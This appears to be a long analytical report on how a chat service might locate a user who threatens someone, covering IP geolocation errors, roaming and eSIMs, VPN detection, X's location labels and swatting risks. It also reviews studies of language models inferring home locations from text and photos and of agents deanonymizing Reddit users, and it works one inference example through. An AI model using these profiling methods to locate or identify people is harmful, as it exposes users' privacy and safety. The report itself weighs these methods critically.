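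IPv6 location data has its own weaknesses. According to APNIC's account of the December 2025 workshop, companies built early IPv6 maps partly by finding users with both kinds of address and copying the IPv4 location, including any mistakes. Akamai, which delivers web content from servers worldwide, still finds devices whose IPv4 and IPv6 addresses have different locations in geofeeds. A service that logs both addresses could treat such a mismatch as a warning. It is unclear from Saxon and Feamster's work whether databases locate phones better by IPv6, since 99.6% of the traffic in their data used IPv4.

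### Roaming: three possible exit countries

A phone abroad connects to a local mast, but its traffic may not join the internet in that country. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) describes two arrangements. With home routing, the visited operator hands all data to the traveller's home operator, which assigns the IP address. With local breakout, the address comes from the visited country. A third arrangement, hub breakout, sends the traffic through another company's gateway, which may be in a third country.

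Home routing seems to be the usual arrangement for ordinary SIM cards. Jang and colleagues cite several studies that found it among major European operators, and a 2022 comparison of three international providers in Spain and Norway that found only home routing. If the man in Leeds went on holiday to Spain with his British SIM, his IP address would still be in London. If he then joined the hotel's Wi-Fi, it would probably be in Spain. A reviewer could easily mistake the Spanish address for an error, even though it correctly places him in Spain.

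Measurements from 2025 show how widespread these arrangements are, although they count prefixes, not travellers. Hariprasad's *Why Mobile Roaming Breaks IP Geolocation* used a month of data from phone apps, including one made by her then employer, IPinfo. It identified 303 IPv4 and 47 IPv6 prefixes that operators probably use for home routing, so IPv6 doesn't prevent the problem. Another count found 258 IPv4 prefixes that appeared only in roaming traffic. IPinfo placed one of these in France in July 2025 and in the United Kingdom a few weeks later, while phones in several countries were using it. Both entries may have been correct about the exit point. IPinfo has a commercial interest in the problem, but its proposal to label such prefixes as unreliable would be useful to a chat service.

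People near borders can have the same problem without travelling. Hariprasad found phones using Vodafone's German network in ten other countries, including France and Austria, mostly close to the German border. Someone at home in Strasbourg, on the French side, could therefore appear to be in Germany.

With local breakout, an IP address would indicate the right country, but there is little evidence that a service can rely on it. Jang and colleagues found that none of the 21 roaming plans they tested used it. They suspect that operators avoid it because they don't trust one another's records of roaming customers' usage.

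### Travel eSIMs

An eSIM is a SIM that a user downloads onto a chip in the phone, which makes it easy to buy a data plan for a single trip. The plans that Jang and colleagues tested came from Airalo, a company with more than 5 million customers at the time. Between December 2023 and April 2024, volunteers used them in 24 countries. In South Korea, Thailand and the Maldives, a local operator had issued the eSIM, so the phone wasn't roaming. The other 21 worked as follows:

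| Where the volunteer was | Operator that issued the eSIM | Where the traffic exited |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Japan, Pakistan, Malaysia, China | Singtel (Singapore) | Singapore |
| United Kingdom, Germany, Georgia, Spain | Play (Poland) | Netherlands or France |
| Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Egypt | Telna Mobile (United States) | Netherlands or France |
| Moldova, Kenya, Finland, Azerbaijan | Telecom Italia (Italy) | United Kingdom |
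| Italy, United States | Orange (France) | Netherlands or United States |
| France, Uzbekistan | Polkomtel (Poland) | United States |

The first row shows home routing and the rest show hub breakout. For at least 20 of the 21 plans, traffic reached the internet outside the country where the volunteer was, with the American plan the one possible exception. An alert based on an IP lookup would have gone to the British police for a user in Nairobi, and to the American police for a user in Paris.

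In 8 of the 16 hub-breakout cases, the exit point was farther from the user than the issuing operator's country, so distance doesn't explain these routes. Traffic from France exited in Virginia, even though the same gateway company had equipment in Amsterdam. Most phones with eSIMs from Play and Telna alternated between two gateway companies, one with exit points in Amsterdam and the other in northern France. Someone who never left Berlin could therefore appear to travel back and forth between the Netherlands and France.

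A long delay can suggest that such a user is not where their IP address indicates. In Pakistan, the median round trip to Google and Facebook over 4G took 389 ms with the eSIM and 50 ms with a local SIM. A service that saw a Singapore address with a delay that long could suspect that the user was elsewhere, but it would learn very little about where. A congested network could also produce the same delay.

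The study covers one seller and a few phones, and the seller's routes may have changed since 2024. Jang and colleagues had to infer the exit countries from IP geolocation, although they checked the results with traceroutes. Even so, the errors are so consistent that a travel eSIM's IP address alone is a poor basis for choosing which country's police to contact.

### Satellites and aircraft

With satellite internet, the exit point can be even farther from the user. SpaceX's Starlink has satellites that pass data to one another before sending it to the ground, so a user can be any distance from the ground station. APNIC's article reports that traffic from many French customers joins the internet in Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom.

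The locations in Starlink's published geofeed mostly appear to be the places customers gave when they signed their contracts. They aren't the exit points. If a dish is fixed to a roof in Lyon, the geofeed is probably better evidence of its location than any delay measurement. But when a customer takes the dish on a road trip, the geofeed still gives only the town or region of their home address.

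The Fijian connections that IP2Location and MaxMind placed in the United States made up about 14% of Nabi and colleagues' 1,196 satellite observations in each database. That figure comes from a single group of connections in one country, so it shouldn't be taken as the error rate for satellite users in general. The researchers don't identify the cause. The traffic may have exited in the United States, or the databases may have relied on an American company's registration. The researchers don't report the same mistake for IPinfo or DB-IP, which suggests that better evidence was available.

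Aircraft are even harder to locate, because an aircraft that uses Starlink keeps the same public IP addresses for the whole flight, and Starlink gives them a fixed country and region even if the plane lands on the other side of the world. Faster geofeed updates wouldn't be a practical fix at present, because location data takes days to reach the databases. The country whose laws apply can differ from both the listed location and the actual one. Under the Tokyo Convention, as APNIC summarises it, people on an international flight are subject to the laws of the country where the aircraft is registered. That may help to decide which country can prosecute a passenger who types a threat, but police who want to meet the passenger need to know where the plane will land.

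### Bluesky's block of Mississippi

Companies sometimes have to make state-level decisions from IP addresses. On August 22, 2025, the social network Bluesky started blocking everyone with a Mississippi IP address. Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains that a new state law required the company to check every user's age and get parental consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000 per user. Bluesky said its small team couldn't build the necessary systems while the courts considered the law.

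Mobile networks can cause such a block to miss users inside the state and cut off users outside it. A phone user in Mississippi whose traffic reaches the internet through Tennessee would keep access, and one in Alabama whose traffic reaches it through Mississippi would lose access. Bluesky's announcement gives no estimate of either error.

The second kind of error can account for many of the blocked users because Mississippi has only roughly 0.9% of the US population. Suppose a service has a million American users, spread in proportion to population, and its database correctly places 80% of the 9,000 in Mississippi, so 7,200 of them are blocked. If the database also wrongly places 0.2% of the other 991,000 users in Mississippi, another 1,982 are blocked, and more than a fifth of all blocked users are in other states. These error rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to emergencies.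 If the database makes each kind of error at similar rates for two places, a lookup that returns the place with fewer users needs more support from other evidence.

Bluesky later let adults in Mississippi back in if they completed an age check, according to a December update to The Nexus of Privacy's *Mississippi, Bluesky, Blacksky, the ATmosphere, Mastodon, and the Fediverse*. The company therefore still has to work out who is in Mississippi. It can discover its mistakes because people who lose access see a message and can complain. But a user whose threat is reported to the wrong police force would probably never know, and has no reason to correct the error.

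### What travel does to account data

Account data can help expose a misleading IP address, but travel makes much of that data misleading too. If the man from Leeds were in Spain using one of the eSIMs in the table, his IP address would be in the Netherlands or France, and a Polish operator would have issued his eSIM.

His billing country would still be the United Kingdom, which is probably where he lives but not where he is tonight. A billing country can also differ from the country where a user lives, for instance if a relative abroad pays for the subscription.

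His phone number would still begin with +44, the British prefix, while all his data went through the eSIM. Internet telephony further weakens the link between a number and a place. A writer in The Internet Protocol Journal (2026) describes using a vintage telephone at a conference in Germany with a San Francisco number, through a server in Sydney.

Most phones adjust their time zone automatically, so his would probably switch to Spanish time soon after he landed. That would suggest he had left the United Kingdom, which neither his card nor his phone number would reveal. The hour alone couldn't distinguish Spain from the Netherlands or France, because all three normally keep the same time. But many browsers report a named zone such as "Europe/Madrid", and a service that stored the name would have a good reason to doubt the location inferred from the IP address. A laptop with automatic time-zone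 updates turned off might stay on British time for the entire trip.

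## VPNs, proxies and privacy relays

VPN customers usually choose the country where their traffic joins the internet, whereas travellers with an eSIM rarely know that theirs joins it in another country. A VPN app encrypts the traffic from a phone or laptop and sends it through a tunnel to one of the VPN company's servers, which decrypts it and forwards it as if it had started there. If the man in Leeds selects a server in New York, the chat service receives a New York IP address, and even a perfect geolocation database would return New York.

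A proxy also relays traffic, though often for a single browser or program. Many proxies run in data centres, but a residential proxy runs on a home connection, so the service sees a household's IP address. MaxMind's *Proxy detection and anonymous IP* warns that residential proxies are harder to detect because their addresses appear to belong to customers of normal internet providers. Some households don't know they host a proxy, since attackers also use hacked computers and routers as relays.

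Residential proxies could cause the worst mistakes in an emergency. Location databases are most accurate for home broadband, so a lookup may well find the right town for the proxy. If police then obtained the subscriber record, it would identify the household hosting the proxy, and officers would go to the home of people with no connection to the man in Leeds.

### A relay that keeps the region

Apple's iCloud Private Relay, part of the paid iCloud+ subscription, hides a user's IP address but keeps their approximate location. Requests pass through two relays run by different organisations. The first sees the user's IP address but not the site they are visiting, and the second sees the site but not the address. According to Apple's *About iCloud Private Relay*, no single party, including Apple, can see both. Lalkaka's *iCloud Private Relay* confirms that Cloudflare operates part of the system.

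iCloud Private Relay users can choose an IP address that matches roughly their city or one that reveals only their country and time zone. They can't choose a different country, according to Apple's *iCloud Private Relay Overview* (2021), and the current version of Apple's *Prepare your network or web server for iCloud Private Relay* still describes addresses that map to the user's region. A service that treated Private Relay like a VPN would ignore country information that is probably right. Apple publishes the relay's addresses, so a service can distinguish them from VPN addresses.

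The relay can only be as accurate as its estimate of where the user is. If it estimates the Leeds man's location from his mobile IP address, it will pass on the same wrong city, London. Users have also complained of larger errors. In the Apple forum thread *Private Relay on iPhone shows I'm in a different country*, a user on the American west coast reports appearing in St Barts, in the Caribbean, for about a month. The report is unverified and doesn't show how common the problem is.

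Private Relay covers browsing in Safari, lookups of site names and unencrypted web traffic from apps. A chatbot's own app normally encrypts its traffic, so its messages should arrive from the phone's usual IP address even when the relay is on. The relay may not always hide Safari users either. MacRumors' *Apple's iCloud Private Relay is Leaking Users' Real IP Addresses* (2026) reported a leak in August.

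### Whether VPN servers are where companies claim

*As Advertised?* (Tkacik, 2018) describes how Zachary Weinberg, then a graduate researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was studying censorship through a VPN server that was supposedly in Saudi Arabia. When he tried a gambling site, he didn't get the Saudi blocking notice. The server turned out to be in Germany.

In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) tested 2,269 servers that seven VPN companies advertised as being in 222 countries and territories. About 90% of the servers did not respond to test packets, so the researchers timed connections through each server to machines in known places. These times included the round trip between their own computer in Frankfurt and the VPN server. To estimate that part, they timed the computer contacting itself through the server, which takes about twice as long as one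 such round trip, and halved the result. They subtracted this estimate from each measurement and used the remaining delays to work out the region in which each server had to be.

The region lay entirely within the advertised country for 989 servers (44%), included that country and at least one other for 642 (28%), and excluded it for the remaining 638 (28%). In this last group, 401 servers were on another continent. The paper's abstract rounds that group's share up to "one-third". False claims were concentrated in countries where few companies host servers. The ten countries with the most advertised servers accounted for 84% of the credible claims but only 11% of the false ones.

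In a newer study, *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* (IPinfo, December 2025, revised April 2026), Dowling, Martins and Donnini connected to 20 VPN services, collected about 150,000 exit addresses and measured the delay to each from IPinfo's own servers. At 17 of the 20 services, traffic for at least one advertised country exited in a different country. Only Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe had no mismatches. All five services that offered a location in the Bahamas used servers in the United States for it. NordVPN's "Somalia" server replied to a machine in Nice in 0.33 ms, which is possible only if the server is in or near Nice.

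IPinfo uses the study to advertise its data against competitors, but a delay that short is hard to dispute. The headline figure of 17 services doesn't mean that most of their traffic exits in the wrong country, and the report's percentages for each service combine countries where it showed the claimed location was false with countries it couldn't measure. IPinfo also found that widely used databases had the wrong country for roughly 8,000 of the 150,000 addresses, or about 5%.

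Similarly, Weinberg and colleagues had found that all five databases they checked agreed with the VPN companies about server locations more often than the measurements did. They suspected that the companies had influenced the databases, but they had no direct evidence.

Correcting these entries would do little to help the woman in Glasgow. If the man in Leeds chose NordVPN's Somalia server, the alert would go to Nice instead of Mogadishu.

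### How many users this affects

There seems to be no public figure for the share of chatbot messages that arrive through VPNs, either by country or overall. General figures on VPN use measure other things. Surveys measure whether people use a VPN at all, which can include one that an employer requires. Download counts include apps that people delete the next day, and VPN companies that announce a jump in sign-ups usually give a percentage without the starting number.

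Laws requiring websites to check users' ages have given people a new reason to use VPNs. In the United Kingdom, VPN apps rose to the top of the download charts in July 2025, when the checks became mandatory for pornography sites. The rankings indicate a sudden increase in interest, but they don't measure how many people kept using the apps or left them on while doing something else.

How misleading an IP address is depends partly on why the person uses a VPN. People who only want protection on a café's Wi-Fi can use a nearby server, often in their own country. Someone avoiding British age checks has to use a server outside the United Kingdom, so the lookup will return the wrong country. In countries that block a service, everyone who reaches it through a VPN appears to be abroad. A chat company could estimate VPN use among its users better than any survey by comparing its traffic with a list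 of known VPN addresses, although it would miss any addresses not on the list.

### How a service can detect a VPN

Most detection relies on such lists. Vendors compile them by scanning for VPN software and collecting reports of abuse, among other methods. *SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025) cites 95–99% accuracy for this approach, but its sources for that figure are the vendors' own pages. The lists can't include a private VPN server that has only just been set up.

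The SNITCH system looks for delays that don't fit the IP address. It first compares how long a secure web connection takes to establish contact (the TCP handshake) and to agree on encryption (the TLS handshake). A proxy typically answers the TCP handshake itself but forwards the TLS handshake to the user, so the TLS handshake takes noticeably longer. Most VPNs forward both, so the times match.

In that case, SNITCH looks up the IP address and finds up to three RIPE Atlas devices within 200 km of the listed place. It compares the round trip to the user with the round trip to these landmarks, and reports a VPN if

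*U* > *L* × (1 + *m*) + *s* + (*d* + *g*)/*v*

*U* is the fastest round trip to the user and *L* is the fastest to a landmark. The margin *m* allows for normal variation in delays, and *s* is the standard deviation of the landmark times. The last term allows for distance, where *d* is how far the landmarks are from the listed place, *g* is the database's expected error, which the researchers set at 100 km, and *v* is the distance a millisecond of round trip can cover, at most about 100 km.

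Suppose the man in Leeds uses a VPN server in New York to contact a chat server in Virginia. Landmarks near New York reply in 10 ms, with a standard deviation of 2 ms, and are 50 km from the listed place. His round trip crosses the Atlantic and takes 90 ms. For that time, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 0.32. The threshold is 10 × 1.32 + 2 + 150/100, or about 17 ms, and his 90 ms is far above it.

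The researchers tested SNITCH on more than 130,000 connections from over 24,000 addresses, using two VPN services and a network of residential proxies, which stood in for ordinary users. SNITCH correctly classified 89–93% of connections in North America, Europe and Oceania, and more than 84% in every region. These figures cover all connections, so they don't measure the share of VPNs it detected.

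Across all regions, after discarding low-confidence results, SNITCH flagged 93.9% of VPN connections, and 89.7% of its flags were correct. Combined with its overall accuracy of 89.1%, these figures imply that about 65% of the tested connections used a VPN and that SNITCH wrongly flagged about a fifth of the rest. The researchers deliberately preferred false alarms to missed VPNs, which makes sense for a login check, where a wrongly flagged user can just enter another password.

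A chat service would have a very different mix of users from the test, in which 65% used a VPN. If 50 in every 1,000 used one, SNITCH would flag about 47 of them, along with roughly 190 of the 950 who didn't. Four out of five flags would be wrong, and each wrong flag could lead the service to discard a good location. The 5% is an invented figure, but the problem remains at any rate well below 65%.

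The researchers could test SNITCH on only 17,300 of the 42,000 direct addresses they measured, because the others had no landmark nearby. The method starts to work when the user and the VPN server are about 500 km apart. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a closer server probably still gives a location accurate enough for security or regulation, but that isn't true if the server is across a border. Dublin is only about 310 km from Leeds, so SNITCH would probably miss a Dublin VPN server used by someone in Leeds, and the alert would go to Ireland.

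The test didn't include phones on mobile networks. SNITCH could misclassify mobile traffic as VPN traffic if it takes a long detour to its gateway or comes from a roaming eSIM. Those errors would still be useful for locating someone, because the IP address's listed location is wrong in those cases too.

Even a correct flag shows only that the user's location is unknown. In the New York example, subtracting the landmarks' 10 ms leaves 80 ms for the trip between the man and the VPN server, which puts him within 8,000 km of New York. That area includes Leeds, but also most of Europe and all of North America.

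Delays are more useful for checking a location that the user has already supplied. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes Client Presence Verification, a method designed to work even when users hide behind VPNs. Three servers around the claimed location measure delays to the user's browser to confirm that the user is inside the triangle they form. The method could support a device location in Leeds, but only if the device had already reported it.

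### X's country labels

In November 2025, the social network X added an "About this account" panel that showed where each account was "based", which let millions of people check X's guess at their country. The panel also showed details such as the app store through which the user connected. According to X's help page, as quoted by Social Media Today, X infers the location from "your aggregated IP addresses", meaning addresses collected over time instead of a single lookup.

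Users quickly found errors. The American author Hank Green appeared to be in Japan, according to Fortune (2025). A user in Canada appeared to be in the United States, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that Starlink "threw us off", as NDTV reports. Three NBC journalists found their accounts labelled with places they had recently visited, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025). Their case shows that when a label aggregates addresses over time, old addresses can outweigh the current one, so the label may give the wrong current location even if every lookup was correct.

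*'Based in Russia'* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes several Russian war bloggers whom X placed in Ireland. For at least one of them, X warned that a VPN might be distorting the location. Russia blocks many social networks, so the bloggers may all have used a VPN company with servers in Ireland. X's warnings could apparently be wrong too. *X’s New “Account Based In” Warning Is Confusing Users* (Verma, 2025) reports warnings on two accounts that X correctly placed in India. X attributed the warnings to information from "one of our partners".

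A user's app store can also be evidence of location, and a VPN doesn't change it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, had long suspected that Iran's government ran some supposedly British accounts. X's panel showed that one of them connected through an Iranian Android app. But the panel also showed a man posting from Gaza as connected through the British App Store, and the Israeli government called his account fake. He replied with a video filmed among tents, saying that he had left Gaza only once, to study in London in 2012. If his store account dates from then, the label correctly identified the store but reflected where he had been thirteen years earlier.

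Soon after the launch, X removed the country where each account was created because the data was "not 100% for old accounts", according to Bier (quoted in Axios, 2025). It also added VPN warnings, said it would correct locations from an older database process, and let users display a region instead of a country. Bier promised accuracy of "nearly 99.99%" and, by November 24, claimed "nearly 99.9%".

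Even the lower number would be higher than the 99.8% that MaxMind claims for countries. Averaging many addresses could make X more accurate than a single lookup, but not for someone who always uses a VPN. X hasn't published its method or test data, so outsiders can't check its accuracy. The complaints don't provide an error rate either, since people with correct labels had little reason to post about them.

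X already had a separate, non-public country setting for each account. According to X's *How to change your country settings*, the company sets the country to the United States when it can't match a user's location to a country where it operates. This is much like MaxMind's old default point in Kansas. A safety team that treated the setting as evidence of a user's location could send an alert to the wrong continent.

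### Whether people who make threats hide more often

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of VPN use between people who threaten others and everyone else. It would be difficult to do well because court cases involve suspects whom police identified, so the data would leave out the people who hid most successfully.

Someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to hide, and Schwartz and colleagues expect malicious users to favour new or obscure VPN servers over the well-known services, though they are writing about fraud and hacking and present no data on this point. But the man in Leeds wrote his message late at night, possibly from an account with his name and payment card on it. He may never have considered that anyone would try to locate him, and if his VPN was on, he might have started it hours earlier to watch a foreign television channel.

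Until somebody measures this, a VPN is a reason to distrust the listed location, but not a reason to take a threat more or less seriously. Many people hide their location for their own safety, and Human Rights Watch (2025) criticised X's labels for exposing them. The woman in Glasgow might also use a VPN to keep her former partner from finding her.

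## What a conversation reveals about where the user is

A VPN changes the IP address that a chat service receives, but not what the user types. If the man in Leeds sends his traffic through New York and then asks which takeaways near Leeds station are still open, his question is better evidence of his location than his IP address.

A conversation can contain two kinds of location evidence. A self-reported location is one the user states outright, as in "I live in Leeds". An inferred location is one that a person or a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) deduces from details the user mentioned for another reason, such as a bus route.

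Chatbot users often mention places. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages from the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model detected personal information in 34.5% of the messages, and about 11% of those, or roughly one message in 26 overall, concerned location or mobility. The category is broad, so many of these messages probably don't state where the user was at the time.

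### How a stated location can mislead

"I'm from Leeds" usually means that someone grew up there. "I live in Leeds" gives the user's home, but the user may be writing from a holiday in Spain. Either statement can be true and still lead to an alert going to the wrong police force.

Researchers who locate people from text often want to know where they live, too. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) labels 527 million Reddit posts with each author's estimated home region, partly to compare them with regional data on attitudes and hate crime. Whether an author was on holiday when they posted doesn't matter for that research, but it would matter to a dispatcher.

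Tense causes a similar problem. A keyword search would find "Glasgow" in "when I lived in Glasgow" but wouldn't detect that the user has left. Language models usually handle the grammar well, but grammar doesn't show whether a statement that was true when the user wrote it is still true. "I've just moved to Leeds" may still be in the account two years later, after the user has moved twice more.

Users often name places in a conversation without saying anything about themselves. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, locates users of X by the location in their profile, if it is valid. Otherwise it looks for location tags on their posts, then for the profile locations of people they interact with, and only then for places mentioned in their posts, which it marks as low confidence. This ranking reflects the researchers' judgement, and it seems sensible for chatbots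 too, since people ask them about places they have never visited.

Fiction is a bigger problem for chatbots than for most services. A user who types "I'm outside her house in Aberdeen" may be writing a crime novel, playing a character or pasting in a message from somebody else. Zaman and Garimella examined 200 flagged messages by hand and noted that first-person statements in riddles don't reveal anything about the user. Even if a reviewer decides that a threat inside a story is serious, the story's setting could still be invented.

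Place names can also be ambiguous. There are Glasgows in Kentucky and Montana, and "Newcastle" could be either of two sizeable English towns, or a city in Australia or South Africa. Population helps with a first guess. Someone who writes only "Perth" is more likely to be in the Australian city of over two million people than in the Scottish one of around 50,000. But people leave out the country when it seems obvious to them, as it does to someone in Perth, Scotland. The surrounding text often shows which place is meant. For instance, a complaint about council tax suggests the user is in Scotland.

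### False addresses and swatting

Some users lie about their location, often for harmless reasons such as privacy. In swatting, a dangerous form of this lie, a caller reports an invented emergency, such as a shooting or hostage-taking, at someone else's address so that armed police go there. The name comes from SWAT teams, the heavily armed units of American police forces.

In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles phoned the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, and claimed to be holding his family at gunpoint. An online gamer had given him the address as his own but no longer lived there. A police officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who did live there and had no part in the gamers' dispute. The caller was lying and the address was out of date, and either problem alone can send police to the wrong house.

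A chat service that reports threats to the police could become another route for swatting. Someone could type a false confession that includes a victim's address and rely on the company to report it. Police might take that report more seriously than an anonymous call because it comes from a known business.

A swatter has to supply a full street address, so a precise address is not evidence that the user is being honest. If a service gives police an address that comes only from what the user said, it should probably tell them so and add that nobody has confirmed it.

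### Cues that narrow down a place

Users who never state a location still leave cues to it. Most cues fit several places, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Cue | What it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | The countries where a chain trades | Unrelated chains share names, such as Target in the US and Australia |
| Transport | The few cities with a certain tram line or fare system | Visitors use public transport too |
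| School terms | A country or region, if the date is known | Some schools set their own dates |
| Spelling | "Colour" makes an American writer unlikely | Dozens of countries use British spelling |
| Prices | The currency | Many countries call their currency the dollar |
| Emergency numbers | 999 suggests the UK, 000 Australia, 911 North America | People abroad know 911 from American films |
| Weather | Places where a storm or heatwave occurred that day | Weather systems cover large areas |
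| Time of writing | A time zone, if the user mentions the hour | Each time zone covers many countries |

Suppose a user writes this in mid-August: "Kids are back at school next week and I still need to go to Morrisons. Tram was off again so I walked home in the rain. It's gone midnight and I can't sleep." The service's clock shows 23:20 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time.

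If it is just after midnight for the user, their clock is an hour ahead of UTC, which fits Britain, Ireland and Portugal in summer, and Nigeria all year. A VPN wouldn't affect this cue, which depends only on the user's words and the service's own clock. Morrisons is a supermarket chain that operates almost entirely in Great Britain. Trams narrow the list to Greater Manchester, the West Midlands, Sheffield, Nottingham, Blackpool, south London and Edinburgh, and rule out Leeds and Glasgow. The rain adds very little. Scottish schools mostly go back in mid-August, and English schools in early September.

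To turn this into a ranking, multiply each place's share of the possible writers by how well the message fits that place, and then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that out of every 100 people who might mention a British tram, 33 live in Greater Manchester, 33 in the West Midlands, 6 in Edinburgh and 28 in the other four areas. Suppose also that a parent in Edinburgh is 40 times as likely as one in England to write "back at school next week" in mid-August. Edinburgh's weight becomes 6 × 40 = 240, and the total is 240 + 33 + 33 + 28 = 334:

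1. Edinburgh: 72%
2. Greater Manchester and the West Midlands: 10% each
3. The other four areas together: 8%

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the factor of 40. With a factor of 10, Edinburgh would still be the most likely location, but at only 39%. If the user had sent the same message in the last days of August, it would point to England instead. In every version, the user is almost certainly in the United Kingdom.

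### The first large test

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can make such deductions about real people, which they describe as the first comprehensive study of the question. They used 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded up to eight attributes of each user, including where the user lived, and rated how certain they were and how hard each attribute was to find. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for difficult cases, whereas the models received only the text.

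The researchers identified locations for 251 writers and were at least "quite certain" of 232 of those locations. GPT-4, the best of the nine models tested, got 200 of the 232 (86.2%) right with its first guess. In one example, the writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. In a much harder example, the clue to Athens is a mention of childhood outings to ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum.

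The 86.2% figure covers both locations that people stated and locations that had to be inferred. The researchers gave 73 of the 251 locations the lowest difficulty rating, for attributes written explicitly in the text, and another 71 the next-lowest, for answers that take no strong reasoning.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring inference alone. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanked out the places, organisations, dates and other identifying details it detected. GPT-4's location accuracy fell to about 55%. This figure may underestimate how well GPT-4 infers locations, since the tool also removed legitimate cues such as the names of local events.

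The labels are judgements. Two researchers separately labelled about a quarter of the data, and where both were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. Most disagreements were mild, such as one choosing Boston and the other Massachusetts. But both researchers read the same comments, so their agreement doesn't confirm that an author lived in Boston.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers the conversation to find out where someone lives. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal private information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot identified the user's location 60.3% of the time. In one, a simulated user from Zurich mentioned alpine peaks, fondue and Glühwein, and the chatbot concluded that the user was in a mountainous part of Europe. Real users might reveal more or less than the ones GPT-4 played.

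### Real chatbot histories

Zaman and Garimella's study is a better guide to chatbots because it uses real conversations and the volunteers stated their own country of residence. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, and asked Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model from late 2024, to infer each user's country from the remaining history. The model could name any country in the world. These are the results for 1,057 users:

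| Country of residence | Users | Placed in the right country | Right when the model named this country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 95% | 88% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% | 98% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% | 99% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% | 98% |

Together, the figures imply that the model identified the right country for about 81% of users. IP lookup is far more accurate on an ordinary connection. Nabi and colleagues found that databases gave the right country more than 99% of the time. For a user with no VPN, the IP address would therefore be much stronger evidence of the country than a model's reading of the entire chat history. The model's reading becomes more useful when there is reason to distrust the address.

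The model wrongly placed 124 users in countries outside the study, 113 of them in the United States or the United Kingdom. Its explanations often cited technical skill as a sign of living in the West, or fluent English without local slang or a local currency as a sign of living in the United States. An alert about a software developer in Lahore who wrote a threat in fluent English might therefore go to American police. Brazilians were easier to place because they wrote in Portuguese. The table also implies that the model placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India.

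It isn't clear how hard the test was. The paper's introduction describes removing place names and other named entities, but its methods section describes using the software that detects them only to audit what people disclosed. The filter for explicit statements covered age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not location. If place names stayed in the text, 81% is a disappointing score, because some people had stated their location. Newer models might do considerably better, and Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that the leading commercial models could extract more.

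A larger test could also use WildChat-4.8M, a public dataset analysed in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). The dataset contains millions of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT models, and it gives a country and state for each user. Those locations probably come from IP addresses. If so, a test on WildChat would partly measure agreement with a geolocation database, and the dataset would list the wrong location for users on VPNs, for whom text matters most.

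### Newer profilers and agents that search the web

More recent work has focused on making the deductions checkable. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used GPT-4o to turn each user's posts into a network of linked facts and record which post each fact came from. On artificial profiles, the system correctly inferred 86.7% of the values for eight attributes, including location, compared with 88.7% for Staab and colleagues' simpler method using the same model. It cites posts for nearly every answer, and two annotators judged that the cited posts supported the answer in 85% of their ratings, compared with 33% for randomly chosen posts.

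Seeing the messages behind a guess is probably worth two percentage points to a safety team, because a reviewer who sees "Edinburgh" next to the messages about a tram and a school can spot that one of them is from a short story. However, the annotators examined guesses about age and sex from real Reddit histories, so the support for location guesses could be better or worse.

Agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web, can look up an unfamiliar pub or road junction. Public tests of how well agents locate people from text alone are hard to find, but two studies examine related tasks.

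*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports how often an agent could name the person behind a Reddit profile after the researchers removed direct identifiers. The agent named 13 of 25 academics correctly and 5 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 7. Among 36 people who asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 26. Someone's name can lead to a workplace and a city, so this is indirect evidence that agents can locate some users precisely. But the researchers chose people whose identities they could verify, which favours those with a visible life online, and the man in Leeds may not have one.

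The agent sometimes gives no answer, which may be as useful as its successes. By contrast, *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed the characteristics of people whose accounts X had suspended, using only a name and a profile picture. An agent that did this in an emergency would name a city even if it had no evidence.

### Photographs

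Users also send chatbots photographs. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including selfies and pictures of homes, and asked 13 AI models where each was taken. They counted an answer as precise if it was within 564 metres of the true location, the limit that California's privacy law uses for precise location. GPT-5 was that precise for 22% of the photos when allowed three guesses. The reasoning models in the test, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 11.6% with one guess, about twice the rate of the 268 non-experts who tried the same task. The models did worse on photos of homes than on selfies in public places, and worse still on selfies taken at home.

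California is an easy choice in some respects, because it is a wealthy place that people have photographed extensively. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world and excluded famous landmarks and direct indications of location. They had the models list visual clues first and then narrow down the place step by step:

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photo |
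|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | $0.12 |

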